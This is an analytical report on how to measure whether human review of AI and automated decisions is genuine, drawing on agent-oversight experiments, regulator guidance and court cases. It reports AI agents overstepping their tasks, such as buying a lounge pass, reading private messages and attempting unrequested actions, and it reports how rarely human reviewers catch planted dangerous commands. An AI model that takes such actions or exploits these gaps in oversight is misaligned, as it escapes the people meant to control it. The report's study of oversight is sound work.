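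The merge rate only drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Someone who trusts the agents would point to the reversals, since the company should have had to undo more changes if reviewers had started approving much worse code. He and colleagues also read the reversals as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they give little weight to the merge rate because a lenient reviewer merges good and bad code alike. Reversals are better evidence, but they miss faults that nobody has noticed.

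The review figures could support a suspicion of rubber-stamping. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and about half received a silent approval throughout. The American surveillance court could explain its high approval rate by the changes it obtained before the final verdict, but this explanation is less convincing for the software company because the human comments that might have prompted such changes became rarer.

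The reviewers do not seem to have become lazier, however. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. By these figures, about 1.7 times as many pull requests received a written comment as before, or slightly more per reviewer. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout the study, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. Reviewers apparently kept up their careful work, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

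Reviewers did not give AI code less attention either. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its goal, those labelled as AI-authored drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than those from people. But all five agents' requests merged faster on average, perhaps because they were narrower in scope.

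Review has also thinned outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. AI pull requests were a median of 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

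Overall, the evidence points to reviewers with too much to read, but it does not give their detection rate.

### Experiments with wrong actions and faulty code

In 2024, OpenAI researchers had people insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and found that a specially trained model caught more of them than paid human reviewers did. Researchers have since also tested how well people review the actions of AI agents.

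Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action.

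Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 Python programmers to produce six short functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct for two functions, visibly failed the automatic checks for another two, and had a defect that the checks did not detect for the remaining two. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge finished answers from an agent that looks things up on the web. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the agent's work as a flowchart, text with links to evidence, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions.

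| Study | What was wrong | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, group approving every action | 7 of 18 actions went beyond the request | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with a hidden defect | 39% (28 of 71), found and fixed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Two of every three finished answers | 39% with the flowchart, 52% with linked evidence, 65% with the checklist |

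The gap between the first two rows fits the prevalence effect. Yan's participants saw an unwanted action in more than a third of prompts and had little else to do, while Anthropic's testers saw one per session and were busy writing code. The studies also used different people and different faults, so rarity may not explain all of the gap. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click.

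Anthropic's result needs particular caution because the company had an interest in it. It published the figures while making "auto mode" the default for many subscribers. In this mode, an automated check replaces most permission prompts, and the check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not have damaged anything of their own. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so nobody can calculate their d′. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss because the commands were obviously dangerous and the sample was large. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

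Yan's group refused about 6 per cent of the necessary actions, so its higher detection rate did not come from refusing everything. Yan also tested showing fewer prompts as a remedy for fatigue. A second group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Most of the unwanted actions that went ahead were ones participants had set to "ask" and then approved. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference is less certain.

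The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Their success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed.

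Programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, and in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is far from conclusive, but it suggests that a visible failure may sharpen attention only briefly. Planting errors close together could therefore make reviewers look better than they usually are.

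In the web study, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasised the steps most, had the lowest detection rate, although the comparison is rough because each display came with different questions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display and tried it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster but judged the answers no more accurately, and when they missed an error they were more confident than people using the old display.

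### Proposals for testing the reviewers

Ghanem, whose list of indicators includes the catch rate on planted faults, also gives a way to check whether that score means anything for the machine's own faults:

ρ = miss rate on the machine's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors planted independently of it

A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer misses planted errors and the agent's own errors equally often. The accounts clerk missed about 60 per cent of both, so her ratio is about 1. A programmer who missed 30 per cent of the planted bugs but 60 per cent of the agent's own would have a ratio of 2, and the test would overstate how well she catches the agent's bugs. Ghanem designed the ratio mainly for AI models that check other models' code, but expects it to rise for people too if they see the machine's verdict before forming their own. He proposes calculating it separately for each type of fault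 and again after every change of model. The proposal is untested, and it would still require finding a sample of the agent's own errors.

Ghanem does not want people to approve every action, however. He argues that when there are too many to read, reviewers would catch more problems by checking a sample of actions within limits agreed in advance, provided the organisation can undo them. The experiments above support his doubts about constant approval, but none tested sampling.

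Mitchell and colleagues see a more basic problem than the volume of review. They argue that an agent's user has to judge each step like an expert while keeping track of a long plan, and that relying on the agent gradually weakens the skills this requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Anthropic's falling catch rate is consistent with reviewers getting tired, but a single session can't show whether they lose skills. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and catching defects, though their sample was small.

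One remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose is planting known errors, or canaries, in the agent's output. An employer could respond to a missed canary by giving the reviewer a break, different work or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the scores to judge performance, and that reviewers may learn to game the measure. They also suggest testing the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deleted file and seeing whether it reports that it can't. Reviewers depend on such reports, so an organisation should know whether they are accurate before it blames a reviewer for believing them.

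### Planting a wrong action

The same agent command can be right in one session and wrong in another, whereas a duplicate invoice is wrong whatever else the clerk did. To plant "delete these branches" as an error, a tester has to know what the user asked for. Anthropic avoided this problem by using clearly dangerous commands, but such a test provides little evidence of whether people would notice that an agent was about to delete the wrong branches.

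Realistic examples of agents overstepping are scarce. To test its automated check, Anthropic collected only 52 real attempts by its agent to overstep in employees' sessions. Employees had refused some of these actions, and others were discovered afterwards. Those discovered afterwards would make better test material, because the refused ones, like the 80 wrong payments that the clerk stopped, show only what people already catch.

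A planted command must also fit what the agent has just been doing. If the agent announces that it will run some tests and the prompt then asks to erase a folder, an attentive user will notice a mismatch that a real error might not produce. Auditors could copy a real session, change one step and rewrite everything that follows, which is much more work than changing a bank account on an invoice. Bugs in code are easier to plant but vary greatly in difficulty. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 8 per cent of the hidden defects in one task and 75 per cent in another.

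The company can cancel a false invoice before it reaches the bank, but an agent normally runs a command as soon as the user approves it, and its next step depends on the result. Anthropic dealt with this by changing only the text on the screen, so that nothing dangerous could run. Yan's simulation had no access to real accounts. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of web pages designed to manipulate their users, had participants watch a playback of an agent. They signalled approval by letting the playback run and disagreement by skipping.

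Simulations and playbacks are the safest options, but people may pay less attention when nothing is at stake. For live work, changing the text seems the most practical method. If the user refuses the planted command, the software should disclose the test and show the real command, which still needs a decision. If auditors plant a bug, the software has to block the merge, and the auditors have to remove the bug before a colleague builds on the code.

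Programmers answer permission prompts often enough for a company to score each person individually. If one command in 200 is planted, a programmer who answers 200 prompts a day would see 60 planted commands in about three months. A reviewer who handles 20 pull requests a month would need five years to see 60 planted bugs, even if one pull request in 20 contained one. For code review, a company will usually have to settle for a score for the whole team.

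The hardest problem is that people may disagree about whether an action was wrong. Yan distinguishes between what the task authorised and what the user would have wanted. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Yan counts this as overreach, but many travellers would be glad of the call. Excluding that action raises the group's detection rate from 60 to 68 per cent.

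Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had the same difficulty. In an earlier study they asked an agent to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. It returned five of the six, and one participant noticed the omission but thought the answer was "probably good enough". Another task was to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed this wanted to calculate the cost in different ways. The researchers later asked people to mark answers as correct or incorrect, and realised partway through that "insufficient information" was a valid reply to several questions.

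Auditors could limit the test to actions that almost everyone would reject. When Anthropic analysed real sessions, it had a model grade each one on how much harm the agent's action could do and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Auditors could use the same two scales and plant only actions that are both very harmful and unrequested. Few people would dispute the resulting score, but it would not cover the airport call or the wrong branches. Covering those cases would require users to write down in advance what the agent may do. Yan's second group had that opportunity and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

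## What regulators and courts accept as proof

An employer that tests its reviewers may have to show the results to a regulator or a judge. European and UK data protection law requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, but does not say which figures would show that a review was real. In aviation, by contrast, EU rules make airports test screeners with projected threats and retrain those who score too low. Elsewhere, laws describe the review in words such as "meaningful", regulators suggest ways to measure it, and courts have mostly relied on other evidence.

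How much an organisation has to prove also depends on why it has a reviewer. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal analysis from London's local-government technology office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, human review in UK law determines whether a decision counts as solely automated. It is also a duty in its own right, for instance when somebody asks for a person to reconsider an automated refusal. Under the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, an organisation that openly automates its decisions needs a person to review only the cases that people challenge. Evidence about each of those files is therefore enough. An organisation that denies automating its decisions needs meaningful review in every case.

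### What two regulators ask organisations to measure

The EDPS published its checklist in May 2026 so that EU institutions could assess their own oversight. It cautions that the checklist is not a formal compliance tool and does not settle where the law requires human oversight. An institution's answers therefore do not establish whether it is complying with the law.

The ICO's guidance on human review belongs to a toolkit for auditing AI systems, and separates "ways to meet our expectations" from "options to consider". Neither text has the force of a statute, but an organisation that ignores an ICO expectation would have more explaining to do than one that ignores an option. The two regulators treat the main measures as follows:

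| Measure | EDPS checklist | ICO toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Override log | Record and analyse every override | Expected, with reasons |
| Detection rate | One example of an indicator | Not mentioned |
| Checks on past decisions | Sample the logs, for example 10 per cent | Expected, for example by testing a sample |
| Planted errors | Introduce regularly, if they do no harm | Optional |
| Time | Measure reaction times and limit the workload for each shift | Expected: a manageable caseload |

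Neither regulator sets a target for any of these figures. The ICO expects organisations to document their target accuracy and how far results may fall short of it, but lets them choose the numbers.

In its 10 per cent example, the EDPS asks institutions to sample and analyse their logs, including different kinds of outcome, but it doesn't tell them to check whether the sampled decisions were right. Someone who analysed a tenth of the clerk's log without tracing any invoices would learn nothing about the errors she missed. Auditors who traced 990 of her 9,900 approved payments would need about 100 hours and would probably find about 12 errors. Together with the 80 she caught, that would put her detection rate between 28 and 56 per cent.

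The EDPS says institutions should use what it calls "red team" anomaly injections only when the tests neither harm operators' performance nor affect individuals, and should record the accuracy and speed of each response. The condition about individuals rules out planting a wrong refusal in a real claimant's file. The condition about performance could rule out much more. Extra targets made the students in one search experiment about 8 per cent slower, so a cautious institution could cite this condition as a reason never to test anyone.

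The ICO describes planted errors as "mystery shopping" exercises in which the organisation provides deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, the test would begin only after the reviewer had objected, which defeats its purpose. The ICO's consultation draft, *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* (2020), was clearer. It described an organisation periodically supplying misleading data that ought to make the human disagree with the AI, to check that the human's input was meaningful. This seems to put the false data into the system, which might handle it correctly and leave no error for the reviewer to catch, so it is safer to plant the error after the system has finished.

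The 2020 draft gave other useful examples of controls, none of them compulsory. Organisations could work out in advance how long a meaningful review takes, test a sample of decisions to see whether the human was right, assess how confident reviewers felt about overturning the AI, and look for individual reviewers whose results stood out.

The ICO's current guidance says that if reviewers can use only the data that the system used, they are arguably not considering any additional factors, and the decision may count as solely automated. In a dispute, this passage could matter more than any of the measures in the table. A high planted-error score would not answer the objection, because a reviewer can catch every planted error without looking beyond the system's data. An organisation would need to show that its reviewers had another source of information, such as a conversation with the applicant.

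The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which could turn some of its expectations into firmer duties. The ICO's *A guide to AI audits* says that its auditors verify that an organisation follows its own procedures and test whether its controls are adequate, so they could ask about a reviewer's results. But in its inquiry into recruitment, the ICO relied on how managers worked and did not need a score. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

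Lawyers are already advising private companies to use the EDPS's indicators. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) tells them to track overrides, detected errors and successful appeals. It also tells them to find out, before buying a system, which logs they will get and whether they can use those logs to reconstruct a decision. The firm accepts that a near-zero override rate is ambiguous.

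### What persuaded the European courts

European judges have considered whether a human review was real without using a detection rate. After Uber told them it had closed their accounts for fraud, four drivers went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that software had made the decisions without meaningful human intervention. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's account of its staff's involvement and found no fully automated decisions, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021). On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. It rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence because the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

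The third driver was the exception. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and according to the law firm BDK Advokati, the court thought this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. Uber had not given the other three a chance to explain their side. An interview is harder to fake than a click, and it gives the reviewer information the software didn't have. It doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the decision, and the court did not require Uber to show that its staff had ever changed one.

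The two courts reached opposite results about largely the same reviews, probably because they required different amounts of support for Uber's description of its own process. The appeal court had also rejected trade secrecy as a reason not to explain the decisions. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by ADCU, a union that helped to bring the case. A newer collective action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides with no human intervention. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has already found that several processes on the platforms of Uber and its rival Ola, including assigning rides and calculating prices, are automated decisions.

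The EU's highest court came closer to relying on an override rate in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks a score predicting whether a person will repay. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her, and the agency argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

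That finding resembles an override rate calculated for low scores alone. The judges didn't ask whether bank staff had read the applications or whether the scores were accurate, so a lender could not have avoided the ruling by showing that its staff had sound reasons for agreeing with accurate scores. The court also set no threshold for "strongly". A bank that often lent to people with low scores could reasonably argue that its staff decided for themselves, but citing overrides of high scores would not address the court's finding. The judgment binds courts in the EU, while UK courts may take it into account but need not follow it.

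In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS says there should be a presumption of automation wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, so that the organisation treats the system as if it ran alone. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation. If a court adopted the idea, however, an organisation with a low override rate would have to explain it, and one with a good system would need an independent error rate to do so.

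### Seconds per claim and successful appeals

American lawyers have used different figures, including the time reviewers spend on each case. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared the treatments with the diagnoses, and the doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna says the process covers routine procedures and takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anybody care.

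At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 decisions would have taken about 100 hours. Nobody can read a medical file that quickly, so critics can challenge the reviews without knowing whether the rejections were right. Cigna's best reply is that the software had already done the reading and the doctors were only confirming a rule. That reply would help if the law required only a correct decision, but it helps much less here because the patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case but let the patients pursue the claim that Cigna had broken this promise.

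The suit against UnitedHealth relies on the results of appeals. The families of two dead patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the insurer had cut off payment for nursing homes using nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won more than 90 per cent of the time, but only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth says that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, including breach of contract, because the insurance documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

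Even if the complaint's figures are accurate, they don't show how many denials were wrong. If 10,000 patients lost their cover, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. The other 9,980 cases would go unexamined, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2 per cent to nearly 100. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90 per cent too high for the whole group. But this uncertainty doesn't prove that the other denials were sound, and the insurer could settle the question by having outside doctors check a random sample of them.

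American judges assume at this early stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so neither ruling established that 1.2 seconds or a 90 per cent reversal rate proves a review was a sham. Both suits survived because of what the insurers themselves had said about who would decide. Companies that advertise human oversight make the same kind of promise, and a customer could hold them to it.

Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a claim individually before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Insurers can still approve claims automatically, which is reasonable because a wrong approval costs the insurer money but doesn't leave a patient without treatment.

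The law would clearly forbid approving denials in batches at 1.2 seconds each. It sets no minimum review time and doesn't require testing the doctors, so cases will be harder when a doctor spends a minute on each file and agrees with the software nearly every time. The word "solely" also leaves room for the evasion that Ben Green found in other oversight rules, because a doctor who glanced at one page of the file could claim to have relied on something besides the recommendation.

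### Blind tests and suspicious rates in other fields

American transport law once required planted tests much like the clerk's. The Department of Transportation makes employers test lorry drivers, pilots and others for drugs. Employers with at least 2,000 such workers, and agents arranging tests for that many, had to send laboratories blind specimens, samples that looked ordinary but whose contents the sender knew. These made up 1 per cent of the samples, up to 50 a quarter. Most contained no drugs, so they could reveal false positives as well as missed drugs.

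The department ended the requirement in January 2018. It considered the blind specimens an unnecessary burden because the laboratories already had to pass inspections and other tests to keep their certificates. The guidelines for testing the federal government's own employees kept a version of the rule.

A planted test that finds few errors is ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate. A good laboratory will pass it year after year, and the people paying for it will eventually question whether it is worth continuing. Yet 50 correct results still allow an error rate of nearly 6 per cent. The other checks may well have justified dropping the rule, but a run of passes of that size could not have done so alone.

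The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, has added invented cases to its analysts' normal work since 2015, though no law requires it. The cases include blood samples, drugs and fingerprints. Hundl and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* in 2020 that the centre had submitted 973 blind samples, of which analysts had completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. The centre can disguise the tests because separate staff deal with the police and prepare the cases, so an analyst doesn't expect to speak to the detective who sent one. In most offices, the person who receives the work also knows where it came from.

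Houston's staff recognised 51 of the test samples, under 6 per cent of those completed. That count is itself useful evidence, because a lawyer who wanted to discredit the scores would first ask whether staff knew which cases were tests. The company could collect the same evidence by letting its clerk report any invoice she suspects is planted.

The best precedent for using extreme rates as evidence comes from the US Social Security Administration, whose judges hear appeals from people refused disability benefits. In the 2010 fiscal year, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, a judge in West Virginia named David Daugherty decided 1,284 cases and approved all but four. He later admitted taking money from a lawyer whose clients he approved, and went to prison. The foreign intelligence court had almost the same approval rate as Daugherty's 99.7 per cent, but its rate had an innocent explanation,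 because applications were corrected before the final version was submitted.

The agency's inspector general investigated the high rates more systematically in 2014. He used the rates only to select judges for review, choosing 44 who, in each of at least two years, had decided 700 or more cases and approved at least 85 per cent of them. The auditors then examined the files for a sample of these judges' decisions and estimated that the 44 had wrongly awarded benefits in nearly 25,000 cases over seven years.

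In an earlier attempt in the early 1980s, the agency selected judges for review because they approved many claims, and an association of judges sued. In 1984 a federal court in Washington criticised the programme for creating an atmosphere of tension and unfairness in which judges might feel pressure to refuse claims. The agency had already changed its methods, so the court did not issue an order. An employer that scrutinised only reviewers who often overrode the system, or only those who never did, would put the same kind of pressure on its reviewers.

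### How each measure would stand up in a dispute

None of these cases was decided on a detection rate, but a company might offer the measures as proof in an insurance dispute. Suppose the company claims on its insurance for the payment that went to the fraudster. The policy covers fraud only if a person had genuinely checked the payment, and the insurer refuses to pay because the clerk approves 99 per cent of what she sees. The company now has to prove that her review was real, while the insurer's lawyers argue that it wasn't.

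The override log can prove that the clerk had the power to stop payments, that she used it 100 times, and that she approved the disputed payment before the money moved. The timing matters because the ICO does not count a review that comes too late to change the decision. Someone outside the accounts department has to confirm that nobody edited the entries and that a person, rather than an automatic rule, made each one. If the software company stores the log, the employer needs a contract that lets an auditor inspect the original.

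The insurer would point out that the log records only an approval for this payment. It would then argue that she must have missed at least half of the errors, because 2 per cent of proposals were wrong and she overrode only 1 per cent. The log is therefore more dangerous to the company than helpful, unless it also holds notes of what she did. A record that she telephoned the supplier about this invoice would probably carry more weight than the other 9,999 entries, as the interview did for the Uber driver.

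**Override accuracy** can prove that the clerk chose which payments to stop by looking at them. If she had stopped 100 payments at random, about two would have been incorrect. In fact 80 were, which luck can't explain, so she wasn't just stopping a few invoices each week to look busy. Whoever decides which stops were right should use the suppliers' records and have no stake in the answer, so it shouldn't be the clerk or her manager.

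An opponent could fairly reply that her accuracy covers only the payments she stopped, and the fraudulent one was not among them. The agent may also have shown her which payments to check, since the EDPS wants systems to show how confident they are in each output. If the agent had marked 90 of the 100 payments as doubtful, she could have stopped those 90 while barely looking at the invoices. The company should record what the agent flagged and calculate her accuracy on the unflagged payments separately.

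**Time per case** can prove that a review did not happen, so it is more useful to the insurer than to the company. If a proper check takes six minutes and the reviewer approved the disputed payment after 20 seconds, the company has probably lost. The company can challenge the six-minute estimate, so the estimate needs to come from someone who timed careful checks before the dispute began, as the ICO's 2020 draft suggested.

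A short review time is not always conclusive evidence against a company. A judge of the foreign intelligence court might sign an order in two minutes after the court's attorney had spent days on the application, and a reviewer can likewise rely on a colleague who prepared the file. The company would have to show who did that work and that the person was free to object. Long times help the company very little, since the insurer will say that the reviewer left the invoice open while she did something else. They are stronger evidence if the company can link them to a problem she found, such as a delivery she queried.

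**Blind re-review** can give a detection rate for real payments, which no other measure does directly. Somebody other than the company should draw the sample, because a company could pick the quarter in which the clerk did best. The auditors should also judge each payment only from the documents that existed when the clerk reviewed it, because an auditor who has read the supplier's later complaint will find the error obvious.

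Opponents will challenge the auditor's judgement as well as the clerk's. Suppliers' books can show who was right about a payment, but nothing can settle who was right about a refused job candidate, so a second auditor has to review the same files without seeing the first one's answers. If the two auditors disagree on 15 per cent of candidates, a manager who differs from either of them on 15 per cent has done no worse than an expert would, and the employer could reasonably say so. Without the second auditor, the applicant's lawyer could present every difference between the manager and the auditor as the manager's mistake.

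The EDPS also objects that sampling may find errors only after they have caused harm, and that people outside the sample have no immediate way to get redress. Re-review is therefore more useful as evidence about a process than as a remedy for the people subject to it.

**Planted-error scores** can prove that a reviewer was paying attention if independent auditors ran the test and can show an opponent's expert the cases, dates and results. The expert will ask whether the errors were realistic, whether the reviewer could recognise them, and whether she worked differently because she knew about the programme. A company that retires each case after use can give old cases to the court without spoiling future tests.

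Courts may need a different kind of planted error from the one an employer needs. The clerk may have scored 40 per cent because she looked at every invoice and noticed 40 per cent of the faults, or because she examined 40 per cent of the invoices thoroughly and approved the rest unread. UK law treats these very differently, because it requires meaningful involvement in every decision. Obvious errors help to distinguish them, because almost anybody who looks will catch such errors. She caught 17 of the 25 obvious errors, or 68 per cent, so she must have looked at at least roughly two-thirds of the queue. Allowing for chance, the figure could be between 48 and 83 per cent.

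Easy planted errors are a poor measure of a reviewer's skill, but they show whether she opened the file, which is often what a court wants to know. If she had caught all 25, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence that she left no more than about 11 per cent of invoices unread. The insurer could still reply that spotting an exact duplicate takes only a glance, not a review of the invoice. A test with both easy and hard errors is therefore better evidence than a test with only one kind.

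A larger problem is that the company would have to disclose its 40 per cent test result. The insurer could use it to show that the company knew its clerk missed more than half of the false invoices and left her in the job. A rival that had never tested anyone would have no result to disclose. Honest testing can therefore leave a company worse off in court, and its lawyers may well advise against it.

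Regulators could reduce this disincentive by requiring the test, as aviation rules do and transport law did for drug laboratories, so that organisations can't avoid a bad score by not measuring. They could also treat a poor score more favourably than no score if the organisation quickly makes changes, such as a smaller queue. Or they could send test cases themselves, as the Government Accountability Office did when it submitted a dangerous study to three ethics boards. The EDPS cites a proposal by Johann Laux that institutions publish the results of tests of their human oversight. This would let outsiders compare organisations, but if publication were voluntary, those with the worst reviewers would be the least likely to publish.
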